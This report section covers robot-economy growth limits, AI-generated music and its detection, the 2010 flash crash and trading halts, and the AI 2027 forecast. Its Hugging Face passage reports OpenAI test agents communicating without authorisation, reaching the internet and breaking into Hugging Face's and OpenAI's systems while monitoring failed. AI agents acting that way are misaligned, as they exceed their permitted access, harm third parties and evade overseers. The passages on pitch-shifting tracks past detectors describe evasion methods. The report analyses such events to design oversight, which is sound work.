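| Steel | 500 kg | 2.6 billion tonnes | 3% of the iron in known reserves |
| Copper | 20 kg | 100 million tonnes | Over four years of mining |
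| Electricity to move | 1 kW | 5.1 terawatts | About 1.5 times current world generation |
| Computing | 1/30 of a server | 170 million servers | A further 2 terawatts |
| Floor space | 10 m² | 51,000 km² | The area of Costa Rica |

There is enough metal for the robots themselves. Power and chips look much harder to supply. Those servers would need about 1.4 billion advanced processors, at eight per server. The table also leaves out the mines, power stations and factories that the robots would build and work in, which would need far more material than the robots.

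Half of everything in the table would arrive in the tenth doubling. Builders would have to finish about 70 square kilometres of factory floor a day if that doubling took a year, and more than 3,600 a day if it took a week.

### Mines, chips and the jobs that are left

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. A delay reduces growth because equipment produces nothing while it waits. In the one-industry formula, a delay of *τ* years lowers the growth rate from *g*₀ to the value of *g* that satisfies

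$$g\,e^{g\tau} = g_0$$

A two-year delay lengthens an economy's doubling time from ten months to about 22 months. This supports Binder's view that construction slows the explosion without preventing it.

Mines are a more serious problem. A new mine commonly takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, much of it spent on exploration, finance and permits. If a mine takes ten years to open and the economy doubles every year, miners have to start work when the economy is 1/1,024 of the size it will be when production begins. Binder's calculation assumes an average delay of six months for all structures, which leaves no room for a ten-year mine. Yearly doubling therefore requires robots to open mines far faster than people do, or governments to waive most of the permits.

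Ore quality also declines. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900, and now dig ore with about 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would have to use ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound inside other minerals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, so this may raise costs without stopping growth. Oil is a firmer limit, because an economy five times today's size would need more than the remaining recoverable oil. Binder expects switching to electricity from solar and nuclear power to lengthen the doubling time to about two years.

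Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people always found substitutes. But people had decades to find them, in an economy growing by a few per cent a year.

The most pointed objection from Binder's readers concerned chips. One argued that advanced chipmaking is so complex and slow to expand that extra money might not speed it up enough, perhaps from the fourth doubling onwards. Another pointed to computer memory, which became scarce and expensive from late 2025 as AI data centres bought up the supply. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build extra chip plants early, but he said he had not investigated the question in detail. His answer does not yet resolve the objection, because an input that makes up a small share of total cost can still be hard to replace. Electricity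 is also tight in his model, and *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

Some jobs may also stay with people. Suppose making a robot involves 20 tasks that cost the same, and machines make 19 of them 20 times cheaper. The last task then rises from 5% of the cost to just over half, even though the worker's pay hasn't changed. Economists call this cost disease. Binder says it doesn't hold back physical growth when the remaining jobs are like babysitting. If people still do one industrial task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short.

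That would take just over four years if output doubled every year. A former lorry driver would have that long to learn, say, how to repair chip-making machines. Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. That is possible, but it is part of what he set out to show.

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Beyond that, the most likely customers are governments buying weapons.

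### Where people could still intervene

The first stage is the easiest to stop because people do the physical work and can refuse to take orders from an AI system. Once robots do the work, governments can still withhold permits, grid connections, mining rights and chips. Officials can also find a factory and cut its power, and a factory can't copy itself overnight as a computer program can.

How much time people have depends on the doubling time. The table compares a factory inspection that takes one month with a law that takes five years to pass.

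| Doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Growth during the inspection | Growth while the law passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years (world, 2025) | 80 years | 1% | 1.5-fold |
| 3 years (China, 2021–2024) | 30 years | 2% | 3-fold |
| 1 year (first robot factories) | 10 years | 6% | 32-fold |
| 6 months (Binder's faster estimate) | 5 years | 12% | 1,024-fold |
| 1 week (very small machines) | 10 weeks | 20-fold | Physical limits come first |

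Inspectors could keep up with robot factories that doubled every year, but legislators could not unless they passed laws in advance. If the factories doubled every week, even the inspectors' reports would be out of date before anyone read them. People would have to intervene before growth became that fast, while they still controlled the materials and the designs.

Anyone who uses this time risks falling behind competitors. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year head start means four times the production, and therefore a much larger arsenal. He expects that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage. China's current five-year plan already puts robotics at the centre of the country's industry,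 according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

Builders could also put their factories where no permits apply. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* imagines 10,000 robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and doubling in number every year, reaching about ten million by 2065. It expects changes on this scale to take decades. People would still have to approve a trillion-dollar launch, but they could do little from Earth afterward.

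People could lose control of factories on Earth more gradually. Early robots may work at machines built for people, so people could take over again if something went wrong. Davidson and Hadshar expect that later factories won't be designed for human workers, because accommodating them wastes space and effort. Tools would then have no handles, and production lines might have no room for a person to stand. People could still switch such a factory off, but they would struggle to run it themselves, and they would be less willing to stop it the more they depended on its products.

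## Music and other arts: machine output and human attention

Machines can take over production in the arts long before they do so in manufacturing, because producing more songs takes only more computing, while a factory needs more steel and power to raise its output. Listening doesn't speed up in the same way, because a three-minute song still takes three minutes to hear. The best figures come from the French streaming service Deezer, which has counted AI-generated tracks since January 2025. These tracks now make up about half of its daily uploads but at most 3% of its streams.

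### Deezer's count of AI-generated tracks

The count covers tracks made entirely with generators such as Suno and Udio, which turn a written request into a finished song. The 2025 figures come mainly from Tweakers' *Deezer*, Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and Deezer (2025). The 2026 figures come from CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026), Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*.

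| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams | Share of those streams that were fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | not given | not given |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | not given | not given |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 0.5% | up to 70% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 3% | up to 85% (for 2025) |
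| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | 85% (for 2025) |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | 1–3% | up to 85% (for 2025) |
| November 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% | not given | not given |

The number of AI-generated tracks Deezer received each day doubled about every five and a half months until June 2026 and has barely changed since. The figures also imply that AI tracks have added to other music instead of replacing it. Subtracting the tracks Deezer identified as AI-generated from its daily total leaves about 90,000 in January 2025, 97,000 in November 2025 and 90,000 in June 2026.

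Fraud explains much of the volume of AI music. Streaming services pay royalties out of a shared pool, so a fraudster can upload thousands of cheap songs, have bots play them, and collect money that would otherwise go to musicians, even if no person ever hears the songs. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* reports that a man from North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than eight million dollars this way, using hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs.

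### How detection works and what it misses

Deezer's tool looks for traces that generators leave in the sound. A generator usually works on a compressed version of the music and then expands it into a full waveform in several stages, each of which multiplies the number of samples per second. The usual way of doing this leaves faint peaks of energy at regular intervals along the frequency scale. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, explain that a stage that multiplies a sampling rate *f* by *k* leaves

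$$\lfloor k/2 \rfloor + 1$$

peaks, spaced *f* apart. If *f* is 1 kHz and *k* is 8 (invented numbers), the peaks are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 kHz. Their positions depend on the generator's design and not on the songs it trained on, so they work like a fingerprint. A detector averages the track's spectrum over time, subtracts the smooth part, and compares the remaining peaks with known patterns.

Deezer says its tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. The company sells the tool, and its own researchers have been more cautious. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) reached 99.8% accuracy with an early detector. When they shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, accuracy fell to between 1% and 3% for six of the nine audio decoders they tested. Retraining on altered audio fixed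 this, but they warned that there would always be some alteration or generator that the detector had not been trained on.

Speeding up a track by 10% moves a peak from 8 kHz to 8.8 kHz, so a detector that checks for it at 8 kHz will miss it. Dugelay and colleagues solve this with a logarithmic frequency scale, on which a speed change moves every peak by the same distance. Their detector slides the known pattern along the scale until it fits, and can also estimate the speed change.

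Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) independently tested Deezer's published detection method in *MUSEBENCH* and found it 97.6% accurate on unaltered tracks. It missed 93.6% of AI tracks with altered pitch or timing, and 36.8% of human songs that an AI model had remixed. It also wrongly flagged 5.6% of a separate set of human recordings from before 2010. The tool Deezer uses may be better than the published one. With 90,000 human tracks a day, Deezer's claimed error rate means fewer than nine false flags a day, while a 5.6% rate would mean about 5,000.

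Deezer's totals suggest that its early counts may have been too low. Deezer says it detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives its total for January 2025 to August 2026 as more than 42 million. That leaves over 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, but at 90,000 a day, uploads in those months could not have exceeded about 22 million. Deezer may have found the rest by rechecking older uploads.

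The count also leaves out most songs people made with some help from AI, because Deezer does not usually tag them. The Decoder cites a Rolling Stone investigation that found leading producers and songwriters using AI generators but keeping quiet about it for fear of a backlash. AI therefore contributes more to new music than the upload figures indicate, but nobody knows how much more.

### Half the uploads, a fraction of the listening

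Genuine listening to AI tracks is even rarer than their 1–3% of streams suggests. Suppose the share is 2% and 85% of those streams are fraudulent, compared with 8% of all streams on Deezer. The AI share of genuine streams is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.15}{0.92} \approx 0.3\%$$

This combines a share from 2026 with fraud rates from 2025, so it is only a rough guide.

The 50% is a share of new uploads, while the 0.3% is a share of all listening on the service, including decades of famous recordings, so the gap between them doesn't show that listeners have rejected AI music. New songs by unknown musicians also get few plays. A fair comparison would count genuine streams per track for human and AI songs uploaded in the same week, and Deezer has not published one. Deezer also keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and gives this as the reason for their small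 share of listening.

AI songs have spread further on services without such a policy. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI-generated track in their library. In a survey that autumn, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. AI tracks could still be a very small share of these libraries. If a library holds 500 tracks (an assumed size) and AI tracks are scattered through libraries at random, 57% of people will have at least one when AI makes up only about 0.17% of all tracks.

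A few AI songs have topped charts. DW reports that "Walk my Walk" by Breaking Rust, an entirely AI-generated act, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart in November 2025. A song made with Suno topped the US iTunes chart in April 2026. Simpson points out in *Daily deliveries keep increasing* that few people still buy music there, so it is unclear how many sales that took.

AI already makes most new tracks on peak days, but not most of what people hear. Companies still have considerable control over whether that changes. Bandcamp has banned AI music, and Deezer has begun to delete AI tracks that are used for fraud or that nobody has played for six months. Tidal plans to remove about 29 million AI tracks by the end of 2026, while Apple Music and Spotify only label them, according to *My Deezer Year 2026* (2026). These policies depend on detection, and people who deliberately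 alter their tracks can evade it most easily.

### Can people tell?

The best-known figure is that 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music. It comes from an October 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos for Deezer, in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. All three were rock, and the human one was from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). The survey counted anyone who misjudged even one track as a failure, according to a reposted Verge article.

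If everyone guessed at random, one person in eight would get all three right and 87.5% would fail. The 97% failure rate is worse than chance, so these particular tracks probably misled people, perhaps because an old recording sounded odd to them. Three tracks are too few to support a claim about music in general.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Echoes of Humanity*. They played 308 people pairs of songs, each with one AI song that a Suno user had posted on Reddit and one human song from a collection compiled in 2019. When the pairs were random, listeners who picked one song as the AI one were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar in style, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% for songs with lyrics. People who had played an instrument for over ten years did better. But 43% of all answers were "both", "neither"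 or "can't say", which all counted as wrong. The newest AI songs dated from February 2025, so songs from later generators may be harder to spot.

Poetry readers did no better with a much older model. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers correctly identified whether a poem was written by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people generally rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence caused by AI.

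A work can pass such a test without being good art, since a dull imitation of a dull song would pass. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns against confusing being indistinguishable from human work with artistic success.

### Does it matter who made it?

Porter and Machery also found that people rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, whoever the real author was. How much listeners like a piece of music also seems to correlate with who or what they believe made it, though the evidence is limited.

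*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports on listeners who were not told who composed two calm pieces. Of those who misidentified which was AI-composed, 79.1% preferred the AI piece, compared with 14.3% of those who identified it correctly. The percentages imply that only seven people were correct, so the 14.3% is one person. Listeners may also have assumed that the piece they liked better was the human one, in which case their preference shaped their belief rather than the reverse.

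Philosophers had a similar argument about forged paintings. Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that a forgery can be as good aesthetically as an original, because the two may look the same. If he is right, audiences have no aesthetic reason to avoid a machine's work once it is good enough. Denis Dutton replied in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that people admire a work partly as something a person achieved. Someone amazed by a pianist's speed will be less impressed after learning that an engineer sped up the recording, even though it sounds the same. On this view, a listener who learns that a machine generated a love song loses part of what the song seemed to offer.

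Evidence supports both positions. Chess audiences still follow human champions even though a chess program on a phone would beat them, which supports Dutton. In the 2026 survey, 54% of people thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. According to Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026), 43% of streaming users said they would skip AI music without listening.

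People's behavior may differ from their survey answers. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that users replay AI songs they like as they would any other song, but "there is much less attachment to AI artists". Background music for studying may not need an artist, but fans who buy concert tickets want to see someone perform.

Quality also matters more when people don't know the author. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked 159 readers to compare short passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Readers with advanced training in writing strongly preferred the human passages when ChatGPT worked from a prompt. After ChatGPT was trained further on an author's complete works, they preferred its passages for writing quality, with an odds ratio of 1.87, where 1 would mean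 no preference. This was a blind test of short passages, so it doesn't show whether those readers would buy a novel they knew a machine had written.

### AI help and similar work

Even if people keep making most of the art that others care about, AI can change what they make. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, had 293 people write very short stories. Some got no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Six hundred other people judged the stories. Those by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness (roughly, whether a publisher could develop them) than those written without help. Less creative writers gained the most. But stories by writers who could get one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than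 stories written without help.

Each writer therefore had a reason to use the tool, but together they produced a narrower range of stories. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a stronger effect in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. When people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, only 6% of ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people who worked without it.

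Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. More than 800 people thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples, some from earlier participants and some from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI examples made the ideas more varied as a group, but no more creative individually. The set-up may explain the difference, because a model's ideas can add variety to a pool of human ones, but people who all start from the same model's suggestions are likely to have similar ideas.

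Go professionals' play became more novel after 2016, but the researchers compared each game with earlier games, not with other games from the same year. The players could therefore all have stopped using the old sequences of moves and still have become more like one another.

### Machine culture

*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann et al., 2023) describes culture as an evolutionary process in which people create variations, pass them on, and select which ones survive, and it argues that machines now take part in all three. In music, Suno creates songs, models pass on patterns from the songs they were trained on, and recommendation algorithms help select which songs people hear. A machine can have a large cultural effect through selection alone.

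People also pick up machines' habits. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, examined transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more after its release. Speech is better evidence of this than writing, because an author may have let ChatGPT edit the text. Some speakers may still have read from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, and a few fashionable words are a small change. But if people's speech and writing then become training data, later models could learn an earlier model's preferences from people who never chose to adopt them. This would be one way for gradual disempowerment to begin in culture.

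### Human authorship in US copyright

US copyright law still requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image, naming his AI system as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

The US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough control to be the author of the output. It had already refused to register the AI-generated parts of an image for which Jason Allen said he had written at least 624 prompts. A person can hold copyright in the parts they created, or in a creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated material. Someone who writes lyrics and has Suno set them to music can therefore hold copyright in the lyrics,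 but usually not in the music.

The human authorship rule for copyright gives companies a reason to keep people involved, since anyone may copy a work that has no human author. But streaming services can still pay for such works, and Lanternier thinks genuine streams of AI songs should earn money. The rule may be hard to enforce. Applicants have to disclose the AI-generated parts of their work, but some detectors miss more than a third of the human songs that an AI model has remixed.

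## The 2010 market crash and the 2026 Hugging Face incident: machines acting faster than their supervisors

When a detector misses an AI-generated song, the streaming service can remove it later with little harm done, but financial trading programs leave far less time for corrections. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within 36 minutes, and regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise them as its own.

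People were slow to understand both events. In 2010, though, a futures exchange had already set an automatic limit, which halted the fall on that exchange before anyone knew the cause.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The main account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and shares respectively. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract, then worth about $50,000, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The figures below for the Dow Jones, an index of 30 large companies, come from the SEC and from the Senate testimony of its chair, Schapiro (2010).

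| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:42 | The Dow is 3.9% below the previous day's close |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading, after the program has sold about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:47 | The Dow is down 9.16% |
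| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the fall |
| 4:00 | The Dow closes 3.2% down |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. Tying sales to volume is sensible when high volume means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of the volume came from fast trading programs passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Volume rose while real buyers disappeared, so the fund's program sold faster. By 2:45:28, the standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level that morning.

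CME Group, which runs the exchange, found that the E-mini then lost 12.75 points, more than 1% of its value, in about half a second. It lost the last six of those points in five milliseconds, far less than the 300 to 400 milliseconds a blink takes. Many of the final sales were stop orders, standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level, so each sale could trigger the next. The exchange's software checks for such chains and, when one would move the E-mini by more than six points, blocks all trades for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading then restarts with an auction.

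The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but it broke the chain of orders and gave buyers a chance to return. CME Group told regulators that the E-mini stopped falling at that moment, while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. The company was defending its own product, and a single episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing supports its case.

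The worst prices were in individual shares. Procter & Gamble fell by about 37%, and another stock that had opened above $40 traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied disrupting the market, pointing out that it had sold only about 1% of the contracts traded that day, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. But a day's total is a poor measure of how much buyers could absorb in those thirteen minutes, and the regulators found that no other trader had changed its E-mini position so much in one day that year. Others were probably involved too. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders he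 intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. The regulators' 2010 report doesn't mention him.

### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of individual E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May. They sorted accounts by how they had traded on the three days before the crash, then checked whether the same accounts behaved differently during it. The high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same statistical relationship to price changes as before, but that relationship changed for the slower market makers, who also earn money by buying from sellers and selling to buyers within the day.

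The two groups together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The fast traders also tended to trade just before the price moved. On the days before the crash, when they were net buyers in one second, the price rose in the next and stayed higher for about twenty seconds.

It is less clear how much blame the fast traders deserve, and Kirilenko and colleagues changed their emphasis over the years. In 2011 they concluded that fast traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 version of their paper, they wrote that fast traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the abstract of the final version, they reported only that the fast traders' pattern of trading stayed the same during the crash.

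A supervisor who checked the fast programs for strange behaviour on 6 May would have found little, because they were doing what they did every day. The harm came from how ordinary programs reacted to an unusually large order and to one another, and it was visible in prices across the market.

### Price spikes too short for a human response

Much smaller crashes were common. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011. They counted a crash whenever a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They counted a spike when a price rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

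Johnson and colleagues noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in danger. Market events shorter than about that long had a different spread of sizes from longer ones. The researchers took this as a sign that markets behave differently on timescales too short for humans to react, when only many competing programs are active.

Critics accept that the events occurred but dispute this explanation. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub, Keane and Poon traced them largely to a type of order, allowed under US rules, that trades immediately on one exchange even if another offers a better price. In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2018), Braun and colleagues found that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the events they studied. So even if programs aren't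 setting one another off, one big order can move a price too fast for anyone to respond when few people are offering to trade. The count of 18,520 is good evidence that people can't supervise such moves as they happen, but much weaker evidence that machines have formed an ecology of their own.

### Limits set in advance

Schapiro told the Senate that the Dow had not fallen far enough to trigger the market-wide trading halts in force in 2010. After 2:30 p.m., the rules required a drop of 20%.

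The SEC reported that within two weeks of the crash, the exchanges had proposed pausing trading in individual shares. According to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes*, a share would stop trading for five minutes if its price moved by 10% in five minutes. One weakness of this design is that the pause begins only after the bad trade has happened.

From 2013 the exchanges instead used price bands, which prevent trades outside a set range. For most large companies the band is 5% on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, no exchange may trade it below $38 or above $42. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Under this rule, trading in the share that sold for a penny in 2010 would have had to stop first at about $38.

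The SEC also approved new market-wide halts on 31 May 2012, according to the Federal Register (2021). A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now normally stops all trading in shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the day. The index was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so the 7% halt would have applied.

Such rules let people govern a process that moves too fast for them to follow. They decide beforehand how big a fall is too big, and a machine applies the decision in milliseconds. Wiener's slow supervisor no longer has to react in time, because only the automatic stop has to act faster than the harm.

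This works in markets because the price is a known measure of trouble that everyone can see. A regulator can act on a 7% fall without knowing whether a war, a typing error or a faulty program caused it.

Stopping the process also requires a single place where somebody can do it. The E-mini trades on only one platform, so one pause stopped all trading in it. Shares trade on many exchanges, and when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares on 6 May, other exchanges carried on. The later rules apply to every exchange at once.

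Someone must also have the legal authority to stop trades that both sides want to make. The SEC, the CFTC and the exchanges they regulate all have some power to do this, as Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) describes.

### How the limits have performed

The market-wide halts got their first real test at the start of the covid pandemic, when they stopped trading on four days in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed these halts for the exchanges, concluded that they worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were largely judging their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

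The bands on single shares have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015 they led to 1,278 halts in 471 securities, according to SEC staff. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other shares. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of its holdings had stopped trading, and some funds reopened at poor prices and then halted again. The exchanges later changed how halted shares reopen. In June 2024 a software fault made the bands fail. Berkshire Hathaway shares worth more than $600,000 each traded at about $185 until the New York Stock Exchange halted them and cancelled the trades.

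A badly chosen limit may make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the markets for the day after a 7% fall. On the first day of trading, prices fell far enough to trigger both limits. Three days later the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them.

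### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was running tests of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it give the sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
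| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take an affected system offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

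About 1,200 agents communicated with one another without authorisation between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026). He works at the nonprofit Redwood Research and was one of three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when the company disclosed the attack three days later, it had told the police about the intrusion but did not know who was responsible. To find out what the agents had done, it had relied on an AI model to rebuild a timeline of about 17,600 logged events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

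### Which conditions were missing in 2026

Investigators worked faster in 2026 than in 2010. The first official account came 12 days after the start of the 2010 crash and 10 days after the start of the 2026 incident. The full report took 147 days in 2010 and 46 days in 2026. The 2010 regulators had to go through data that included quotes for over 7,800 securities for every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

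Speed explains much less of the 2026 failure, though. The E-mini's final plunge took half a second, whereas OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face. If the 17,600 events were spread evenly over the five days from 9 to 13 July, one arrived about every 25 seconds, and a team working in shifts could have read them as they came in. In Wiener's terms, the supervisors had enough time to act but did not recognise what they were seeing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

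OpenAI most clearly lacked an agreed measure of when a test had gone wrong. It had alerts, but whoever was on call had to decide how to respond, and its account describes no threshold that would have ended the test automatically. A simple rule might have been to stop any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI had already seen this happen in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The rule would sometimes stop harmless tests, as trading halts sometimes stop harmless trades.

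OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had left them out of the tests to measure the models' full abilities. The claim about the safeguards is plausible, though OpenAI made it after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A fall in prices is also easier to measure than an agent's misconduct, which may take a form that nobody has listed.

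OpenAI controlled the computers the agents ran on and could have switched them off, but it did not know about the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems. From 13 to 19 July, while Hugging Face was trying to work out who had attacked it, the agents went on to target OpenAI's internal networks. US stock exchanges solved a similar problem by agreeing to halt trading together, but AI companies had no such shared system in July.

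OpenAI also had full legal authority over its own tests. No outside body had standing power to halt them the way the SEC can halt trading in a share. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish such a detailed account. OpenAI itself decided on the pauses in training that followed.

People could also undo more of the damage in 2010 than in 2026. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of 2010, and most prices recovered the same afternoon. Hugging Face replaced its stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines, but nobody can reliably take back private data once an intruder has copied it. OpenAI now says that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". A faster safeguard would have helped in July only if someone had already decided what should trigger it.

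## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions: how far AI development can be foreseen

People can set limits in advance only for things they foresee. The best-documented attempt to foresee AI development is Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, produced the scenario and has since revised its forecasts in public. It delayed its predicted dates by several years in December 2025, then moved them earlier in April, August and November 2026, so the latest forecast is close to the original.

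### Milestones and dates

When the scenario came out, most of its authors considered 2027 or 2028 the most likely single year, but they gave much later years enough weight that their medians, the dates by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, were later than 2027. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, shows how wide the spread can be. He gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

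The group's forecasts use several milestones:

- An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

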